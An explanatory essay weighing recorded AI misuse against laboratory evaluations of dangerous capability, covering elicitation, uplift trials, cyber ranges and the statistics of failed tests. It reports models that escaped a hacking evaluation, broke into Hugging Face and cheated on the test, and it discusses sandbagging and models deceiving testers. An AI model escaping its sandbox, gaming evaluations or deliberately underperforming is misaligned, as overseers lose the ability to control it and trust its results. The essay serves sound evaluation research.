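# Real-world misuse and laboratory evaluations as evidence of dangerous AI capability

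## How each kind of evidence is produced

AI systems that write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers can also help people do harm. Developers and governments have two main kinds of evidence for judging how much they help. Misuse in the wild is harmful use of an AI system by real people against real targets, such as a thief having a chatbot write a password-stealing program. A capability evaluation is a controlled test of what a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do, such as whether it can break into a dummy network. Developers often run these evaluations before releasing a model.

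Both kinds of evidence can affect how developers protect and release a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed twelve developers with published safety policies and found that nearly all set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer adds stricter protections or, as with Anthropic's Mythos model, withholds it from general release. Not every impressive result should count towards such a threshold. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reserves the word "dangerous" for a capability that weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By that definition, a model that explains uranium enrichment very well isn't necessarily dangerous, because the person asking would still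 need centrifuges.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, as distinct from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that has the ability may still fail a test because its training makes it refuse, because the tester wrote a poor prompt, or because it performs below its ability when under evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Conversely, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that tests of propensity also measure ability when their situations vary in difficulty.

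*PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their propensity to use dangerous capabilities and found that the scores were largely unrelated to the models' positions in a popular ranking of general ability. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should examine propensities as well as capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

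When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intent, and the model's own tendencies matter mainly through what it refuses. Those tendencies matter a great deal when no misuser is involved. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as dangerous capability combined with misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend. The episode has features of both kinds of evidence, because it caused real damage but happened during a laboratory test and involved no misuser.

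Any measure of capability assumes a particular setup of people and software. Autonomous capability is the most a model can achieve with no human help during the task. Assisted capability is the most a model and a human operator of a stated skill can achieve together, so the same model will have a different assisted capability with a professional security tester than with a novice.

### Elicitation, scaffolding, uplift and safeguards

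Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The EU code requires its signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures for eight leading models. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation, but found no mention of any for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

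Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator app that improves a model's mathematics. In hacking, the scaffold may let the model spend hours running commands, reading the results, saving notes and choosing the next command.

Uplift is how much better a person does with the AI than with the other resources available to them. If a home cook makes a decent soufflé from a chatbot's recipe but would have done as well with the cookbook on the shelf, the chatbot has provided no uplift. Organisations use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, that the UK's AI safety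 institute uses the term in relation to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has applied it to improvements between model versions.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use. They complicate testing because evaluators may not be able to tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. Developers therefore sometimes evaluate a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

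### The three laboratory methods

Zhang identifies three principal methods for evaluating misuse risk: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and whatever scaffolding they choose. Some tasks are quiz questions. LAB-Bench, a biology test, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice items on reading papers, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and a virology test has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory problems. Other tasks are long practical exercises, such as working through a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers can stage and measure attacks. Testers use software or a marking key to count the tasks the model completes, and the developer reports a percentage, often beside the score of human experts.

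That percentage depends on the scoring rule. Many hacking evaluations count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, and OpenAI has reported results using twelve attempts. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, its score under the twelve-attempt rule is about 72 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but the first applies to a single attempt and the second to an attacker who can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked.

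Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover a wide range of questions, but they capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model that real misuse involves. Expert red-teaming tries to capture more of it. Specialists receive a brief, a set number of hours and a level of access to the model, then play the adversary. A biologist, for example, might ask the model to plan experiments, rank good ideas above poor ones and act as a laboratory assistant. The specialists assess whether they can extract dangerous help and, in their professional judgement, how good that help is. The developer then publishes a summary, usually in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In Anthropic's exercises on Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the emerging view was that the model multiplied a researcher's effort without producing truly novel insights. Such judgements are informative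 but hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues report that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

Human uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to work with or without the AI, and give everyone the same task. They measure the participants' performance, such as accuracy, completion or time taken, and report the difference between the groups with its statistical uncertainty. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference to the AI, unless people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot or the developer updates the model during the trial.

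The results so far depend heavily on the task. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary web search. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeds without AI, 4.7 times the odds means roughly one in three succeeds with it. A trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. These findings are compatible because writing a plan and finishing an experiment are different achievements, but any one of the studies would be misleading on its own.

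Laboratory trials are also slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls for direct observation of participants, for both data and safety, and allows weeks to months for ethical review, experiments and interpretation. According to the paper, most volunteers would probably be highly motivated college students with some knowledge of AI. They may not resemble the people who might misuse it.

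Outsiders can learn little from a score alone because it depends on so many choices. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to document the system version, test environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria, along with the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk.

### From activity to published case

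Misuse cases are discovered rather than designed, and who discovers them affects what the public eventually learns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several ways this happens. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus, which led to an investigation. In another case, a group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner alerted the company to an account in the Central African Republic. Internal investigations uncovered most of the weapons cases.

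Victims and security firms start from signs of an attack, such as strange logins, malicious files or missing data. In July 2026 Microsoft's researchers described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that Anthropic ties to a Russian espionage group among its own users. Such evidence complements the AI provider's, because a provider can read the requests but, as Anthropic says of influence operations, loses sight of an operation once it goes live. Victims see the damage but may have no way of telling whether an AI contributed to it, or which one.

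Investigators then link accounts, infrastructure and content. Anthropic used shared hosting to connect about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one operator, and then to a French advertising agency. Investigators' confidence varies when they attribute an operation to a threat actor, a person or group that carries out or plans a harmful operation. Anthropic gives each threat actor an internal code. It describes the Russian espionage group as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group, but names no entity behind the drafting of an anti-torpedo specification.

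Misuse can be hard to attribute to a single model, even though the provider knows which of its products answered, because some actors combined Claude with other systems. The platform behind the blocked grant application used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, so the traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. Nearly all the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, an illicit attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class.

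Disruption mostly means banning accounts, adjusting filters and passing information to authorities and other companies. It can be short-lived: the operator of the biology platform was back within days. A surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's state intelligence service runs on local models, so banning accounts can't shut it down.

Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and how much detail to give. For many hacking cases it released indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that others can check. For the biological cases it withheld the institutions, the countries and the specific agents or techniques. The company says that the published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Its chapters on influence operations, weapons and biology contain twenty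 cases in total, whereas Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The periods differ and many of those bans will have been for lesser offences, but the gap gives some idea of how few enforcement cases are published.

The published cases cannot be used to estimate the rate of misuse, the skill of the average misuser, or the share of attempts that fail. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, but that was one unusually productive campaign. Cases are selected for notability, which favours ambitious and successful operations, and they leave out anyone who avoided detection. Nobody knows how many people avoided detection or how skilled they are. The company judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group, so investigators have to imagine how the same people would have fared without Claude.

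### The question

Recorded misuse shows what people did with AI, but the risk from autonomous AI depends on what it could do without them. Even in the most automated operations that Anthropic describes, humans stayed heavily involved in selecting targets, turning findings into money and reviewing results. Recorded misuse may overstate what AI can do alone, because people supply what it lacks. It may also understate what AI can do, because many misusers are unskilled. Evaluations can test AI without human help, but, as Anthropic concedes, evidence that AI has a capability does not establish that anyone would use it to build a weapon.

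Real-world misuse and laboratory evaluations can be compared on four points. Realism, or ecological validity, is how far a test result carries over to the real setting the test stands for. Effort is how hard testers or attackers work to draw out a model's abilities. Motive is what the people involved want, and therefore which abilities they bother to use. Checkability is how far outsiders can confirm what a developer, a victim or a laboratory reports.

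## When misuse sets a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

The probability that an attack succeeds, P(m, h, e, s, d), depends on at least five things: the model (m), the operator's skill (h), the elicitation (e), the safeguards (s) and the difficulty of the target (d). Skill here covers whatever a person contributes during the task, so h = 0 means that nobody helps. Harder targets and stricter safeguards lower P.

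Turning that probability into a capability requires a decision about how reliable success has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a task as within a model's ability only if the probability of success passes a fixed minimum, so that lucky guesses don't count. With such a minimum, r, the definitions become:

- A(m), autonomous capability: the greatest d for which P(m, 0, e, none, d) is at least r, under the best elicitation that anyone could apply. People may still build the scaffolding beforehand.
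- C(m, h), assisted capability: the greatest d for which P(m, h, e, none, d) is at least r, under the best elicitation that an operator of skill h could manage.

Both definitions leave out safeguards, because a filter or an account ban restricts access to an ability that the model still has.

Suppose a criminal of middling skill uses a model to break into a network of difficulty d. Then C(m, h) is at least d for that criminal, since a maximum can't be lower than a difficulty already reached. Active safeguards would strengthen this inference, because the criminal would have had an easier time without them. More skilled criminals could presumably do the same, but less skilled ones might not be able to. The break-in sets no bound on A(m), because the criminal may have supplied an essential step. It also doesn't show any uplift, because the criminal might have succeeded without the model.

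A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only success rates below 5 per cent. If nine failures went unrecorded, the same success rules out only rates below about 0.5 per cent. A recorded attack therefore proves assisted capability of d only in the sense that d is possible. Establishing that capability at a demanding value of r would also require a count of the failures.

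### An attack in ten steps

Consider an attack with ten steps that succeed or fail independently. The AI succeeds at eight of them with probability 0.9 each and at the two hard ones with probability 0.3 each. Alone, it completes the attack with probability 0.9⁸ × 0.3², which is 0.43 × 0.09, or 3.9 per cent. If an expert takes over the two hard steps and succeeds at each with probability 0.95, the result is 0.43 × 0.90, or 39 per cent. If a novice takes them over instead and succeeds at each with probability 0.4, the result is only 6.9 per cent.

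The AI is a tenth as likely to succeed alone as it is with the expert. Investigators who reconstruct the expert's attack will find that the AI did 80 per cent of the steps, and they might wrongly conclude that it was 80 per cent of the way to doing the job alone. Counting steps gives each one the same weight, but the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps, so a single step at 0.3 reduces it more than eleven steps at 0.9.

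The investigators could also underestimate the AI by wrongly inferring that it can't do the hard steps because they never saw it attempt them. It succeeds at each three times in ten. Its chance of completing the whole task alone is 0.039 per attempt, so if failures carry no penalty, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰⁰, or 98 per cent. If r is one in two, the AI has the capability when the task is defined as a campaign of 100 attempts, but not when it is defined as a single attempt.

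That 98 per cent depends on assuming that failure carries no penalty and that one failure doesn't affect the next. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

| Conditions | AI alone | AI with expert |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.9% | 39% |
| 100 independent attempts, no penalty | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Repeated attempts, each failure with a 10% chance of alerting the defender and ending the campaign | 29% | 86% |
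| 100 attempts on one target, where each hard step either always works or never does | 9% | 90% |

The expert matters much more when failures can alert the defender, because the AI alone needs about 26 attempts on average to succeed, while the AI and expert together need fewer than three. If the first failure locks the attacker out, the AI's chance of success alone is its single-attempt rate of 3.9 per cent.

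The last row covers failures that share a cause. Suppose the AI's 0.3 success rate on a hard step depends on the target instead of luck, so that its method always works on three targets in ten and never on the other seven. It can then complete both hard steps on only 9 per cent of targets. A single attempt still succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time on average, but repeated attempts against the other 91 per cent of targets are useless. An attacker can recover the 98 per cent chance of at least one success by trying 100 different targets, but only if any victim will do.

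Elicitation can change the result without changing the model. Suppose a scaffold saves progress and gives the AI five independent tries at each step, and the AI can detect when a step has worked. Its chance of completing the attack alone then rises from 3.9 to 69 per cent.

The share of steps a model completes can be a badly misleading guide to its chance of finishing an attack. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a cyber range, a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and, by its estimate, 20 hours of human work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The average understates the success rate at each step because a run that stalls never reaches the later steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a success rate of about 96 per cent at each would produce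 the three in ten, while a rate of 69 per cent (22 out of 32) would produce a complete run only about once in 160,000 attempts. In later AISI tests, described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, although with so few attempts chance could account for the difference.

### When a ceiling carries over

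People worried about autonomous AI would find an upper bound more useful than a lower bound. Suppose we were certain that nobody of skill h could get past difficulty c with model m, so that C(m, h) is at most c. This would limit the model's autonomous capability, A(m), to c only if A(m) is no greater than C(m, h), which requires that human help never makes success less likely. In the ten-step attack, a novice who insists on doing the hard steps and succeeds at each with probability 0.2 reduces the chance of success from 3.9 to 1.7 per cent.

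An ideal operator would meet the condition automatically by letting the model work alone whenever it did better that way. Real operators often can't tell when the model would do better alone, and few could build the scaffolding that a specialist team would.

Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that the condition often fails. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The better of the two was sometimes the human, so this figure alone doesn't show that people held the AI back. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly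 on older kinds of AI. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and none of the experiments concerned crime. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the human and the AI divided the work into separate sub-tasks, as the expert does in the ten-step attack. That finding is exploratory, but it is a reason to expect a competent attacker to do better than the average participant in these studies.

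In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several leading models and, for the most involved tasks, up to 13 hours. The novices averaged 25 per cent on a test of molecular biology, while the best model alone scored 49 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the novices averaged 42 per cent and the best model scored 61 per cent. The models working alone had only one prompt per question on these tests, so better elicitation might have widened the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 28 per cent and the best model 21 per cent. A few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, which may account for some of the novices' lead.

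*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous agents with human teams that had an AI assistant, on 17 new hacking challenges in a 24-hour university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 in model fees. The researchers traced much of the human teams' difficulty to poor prompts and missing context. The comparison isn't a clean test of the condition, because the agents had different scaffolding from the humans' assistant and the second-place agent was the best of twelve configurations. Tang and colleagues saw agents get stuck in loops that a person could have broken with a brief instruction, and they recommend occasional human steering. An operator who intervened only at those moments would probably have beaten the agent alone, even though most of the contestants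 did not.

An upper bound on what ordinary misusers can achieve with a model is not an upper bound on the model's capability. Recorded misuse rarely sets an upper bound even on what those misusers can achieve. To do so, the record would have to include capable people who tried hard at more difficult targets and failed. But successes are more likely to be published, and misusers may stop once they have what they want.

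The absence of a type of attack from the record is even weaker evidence. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes a report's finding that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". But Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated attack from start to finish. A record of misuse alone would also omit the Hugging Face break-in, in which no one misused an AI.

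### Why evaluations give floors too

Misuse doesn't set an upper bound on capability, and in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that laboratory evaluations can't either, even though testers can choose hard targets and record every failure. Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that success in a test shows that a model can do at least that much, but failure shows only that these testers, using these methods, didn't bring the ability out. In the notation above, a test measures P under the elicitation that the testers tried, while capability is a maximum over all elicitation, and nobody has a principled way to estimate the gap between the two.

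Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test in which models exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. After researchers on a project called Naptime gave it new scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at each component of an attack may still learn the missing skill from the material available during the task.

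AISI found that the number of steps models completed on its cyber ranges kept rising with the computing budget, with no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular skill from the operator. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have mistaken the effect of the budget for the limit of the model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), whose experiments used one simple scaffold, describes its results as a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that does not report how the capability was elicited as a claim only about the testing configuration.

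Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle work for misuse. Attackers can use only the abilities that humans manage to elicit, so testers need to be better than the attackers at finding and exploiting the model's dangerous abilities, but they don't need to elicit the most the model can do. If the testers have tried everything the attackers might try, without success, that sets an upper bound on misuse.

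Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using a helpful-only version of the model, or by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the dangerous task. The advantage lasts only while attackers can't do the same. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them, testers lose most of that advantage. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not nation states, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to match deliberately. They considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to elicit some abilities.

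Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that a red team can get as much from a model as amateurs can. It argues that a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and that each member is probably more skilled. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can read about it too. No team can match the whole machine-learning research community over several years, so the organisation recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. That works only if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it.

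Even if evaluators elicit more capability from a model than human attackers can, they haven't established what a misaligned system might do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a system, choosing its own methods, might use abilities that no human has elicited. It might also recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately underperform. Developers can try to prevent this by fine-tuning the model on examples of good performance, but nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Redwood Research therefore treats estimating what a human adversary could elicit and estimating the worst the model might do by itself as separate tasks, and considers the model's own behaviour much harder to bound.

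### How much a failed test proves

If skilled people work on a model for months with good tools and it still fails at a task, it probably can't do it, though the evidence isn't conclusive. *The Evals Gap*, an essay on the shortcomings of evaluations, prompted an exchange titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* One participant conceded that evaluations can't strictly guarantee that a model lacks a capability, but thought they could give probabilistic guarantees. Evaluators would measure how performance grows with spending on elicitation, then predict what a well-motivated actor could get from the model with, say, a million dollars and four years of further research. If the upper end of the prediction's 95 per cent range crossed a danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

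A model's failure on tests is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the tests have a low miss rate, meaning they rarely fail to reveal an ability that is there. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can carry out some attack, and the model then fails the tests. If the tests would detect the ability nine times in ten, the probability falls to 9 per cent. If they would detect it three times in ten, the probability falls only to 41 per cent.

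Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the miss rate formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the highest level detected as the estimate of how dangerous the system is. The tests never detect dangers beyond the system's true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, and the system's true level D is past a threshold d*, the probability that they miss the crossing is e^(−k(D − d*)). With k = 2, the tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 14 per cent of the time, and one two units past it 2 per cent of the time. Failure to detect a crossing is therefore good evidence that a system isn't far past the threshold, but poor evidence that it isn't just past it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that putting accurate numbers into the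 model will usually be hard.

Part of the miss rate comes from bad luck, and more attempts can reduce that part. The AI in the ten-step attack would fail ten independent attempts in a row 67 per cent of the time, so a laboratory that stopped at ten would probably report that the AI couldn't carry out the attack. If all of 100 attempts failed, the laboratory could say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate was below 3 per cent, but only for the scaffold and prompts it used. More attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's original setup would have measured the 5 per cent more precisely without revealing the 71 per cent.

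Estimating how often testers overlook a better method is harder. One approach is to hide an ability on purpose and see whether testers can find it. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain abilities only in response to a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model a few worked examples or writing the start of its answer worked reasonably well, but manipulating its internal activity did not. Such experiments measure how often testers miss a hidden ability, but Redwood Research notes that natural underperformance may work differently from the artificial kind, and that researchers can only check for abilities they already know how to make a model display.

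A commenter in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* makes an informed guess that the amount of unelicited ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now train models by trial and error on many of the tasks that matter. Performance on those tasks could serve as a rough upper estimate for messier ones. But AISI still describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks.

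Developers arguing that a model is safe because it is incapable can allow for all this by leaving a margin. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls for elicitation that comes close to the model's ceiling, or a reliable way of extrapolating to it. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers such arguments conservative only when the margin is large. GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone builds around it, but developers can't assume the same of a model that narrowly fails tests of dangerous capability.

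A complete argument for inability can be less certain than any of its parts, because the doubts about each part accumulate. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could cause harm, such as letting a non-expert attack as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. It then chooses test tasks to represent each one and shows that the model fails them under good testing conditions. Each step rests on an assumption that could be false, and Goemans and colleagues say that the template doesn't guarantee safety. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of that argument with only seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed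 about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because the probabilities multiply, as they do for an AI attempting the ten-step attack. Barrett and colleagues caution that this result assumes independent components that must all hold, and that several separate lines of evidence for the same claim might do better.

For misuse, the probabilistic reply largely succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can assess misuse if they are better than attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities, and people can judge with reasonable confidence whether a team has outdone amateurs. The miss rate is much harder to estimate when the attackers are well-resourced states or the weights are public, so a model's failure on a test should change opinion less in those cases.

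The reply is weakest for a system that may be misleading its testers, because all its failures could have the same cause. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model with a dangerous ability would recognise every test of it and deliberately fail. A tester who initially thought the model was as likely as not to have the ability could watch it fail a million tests and still have to put the probability at about 5 per cent. Redwood Research suggests looking for signs of the deception itself, such as a sudden drop below a previously smooth trend, or failure on easy problems by a model that solves harder ones. Finding no such signs could justify a figure below 5 per cent.

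## How closely tests resemble real operations

Even when testers draw out a model's abilities well, they measure them in a setting they built. Five features of that setting determine whether the result carries over to a real attack: the task, the environment, the defender, the length of the operation and the consequences of being caught. Any of these can make a test easier or harder than a real attack, so a laboratory score may overstate or understate what the model could do in practice.

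### One break-in in four settings

Suppose an attacker wants administrator control of the servers where a company keeps its research. The easiest way to test whether a model could gain that control is to ask it questions. A tester might describe how the company stores its passwords and ask which of four weaknesses an attacker could use. The tester has then done much of the attacker's work by deciding that the passwords are worth looking at, and the model never has to carry anything out. But a quiz can also be harder than a real attack, because a model that answers from memory can't consult a manual, run a command to see what happens or go back and correct a mistake.

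In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets access to a computer system and must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag, which might be in a file that only an administrator can open. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Contestants have an advantage over attackers because they know that a solution exists and the flag confirms that they have found it. But they have to solve the puzzle as set, while an attacker who can't get past a login page can try another machine or trick an employee into revealing a password.

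A cyber range links many such problems together. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated takeover of a network, which Mythos Preview completed in three of its first ten attempts. The attacker starts with access to the network and follows a route the designers built into it. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The range is still harder than a single exercise, because the model has to keep track of what it has found and recover from dead ends.

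The length of a test can also obscure what it measures. AISI designed another range, Cooling Tower, around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts.

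Designers of cyber ranges make sure there is a way in, but a real company may not have one, and its security team may disconnect the attacker at any moment. The company may also have weaknesses that few ranges reproduce, such as forgotten servers, reused passwords and hundreds of employees whom an attacker could fool. A real operation can last for months, which gives defenders longer to notice it but also lets the attacker wait for an opportunity. A test with a fixed budget rarely allows that. A spy agency that is caught might lose a method that took years to develop, while a criminal may move on to the next company. Alerts go unread on many real networks, so a range that ended every run at the first alert would be harsher than those networks.

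### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range that is harder than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gives it only an objective, which is to gain administrator control of the research systems.

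OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, its success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

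GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted that with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and that the useful comparison would be with human attackers.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Some of the other test conditions made the tasks easier than real operations, and others made them harder.

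| Feature | Easier than a typical company | Harder than a typical company |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One narrow goal, with nothing to steal or damage afterwards | No planted route |
| Environment | A small network; one Windows protection switched off; a setup error that exposed internal systems | No staff to deceive, no cloud services, no neglected old systems; no internet access for the model |
| Defender | Nobody watching or responding | Automated protection against malicious software; expert review of the design |
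| Length | No need to keep access after reaching the goal | A limited budget for each run |
| Cost of being caught | None | Nothing comparable |

A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI says the models effectively began with a foothold inside the company, and it plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version.

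The absence of a security team could matter even more. If a team had a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, a 15.4-hour run would finish 20 per cent of the time and a 42.6-hour run only 1 per cent of the time, so two models that succeeded in every completed test run would differ greatly as attackers. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a constant rate is too simple because a model can do some of its work, such as building tools, on its own machine, where defenders can't see it. Speed made no difference to whether the two models solved Zero Energy, but it could decide the outcome on a monitored network.

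AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do to this kind of network, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve on it. But AISI didn't test the models against a security team that responds, so the result doesn't establish a minimum for what they could do against a company that has one.

The institute also says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that tier is devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Whether Zero Energy meets that criterion depends on what counts as hardened.

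AISI has since tested models from other developers on three new ranges with stronger security measures than its early ones. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

### Authorised tests on real software

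Tests can more closely resemble real operations when testers attack real products with permission. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model must find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a stated goal. Irregular sorts the challenges into four levels.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
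|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |

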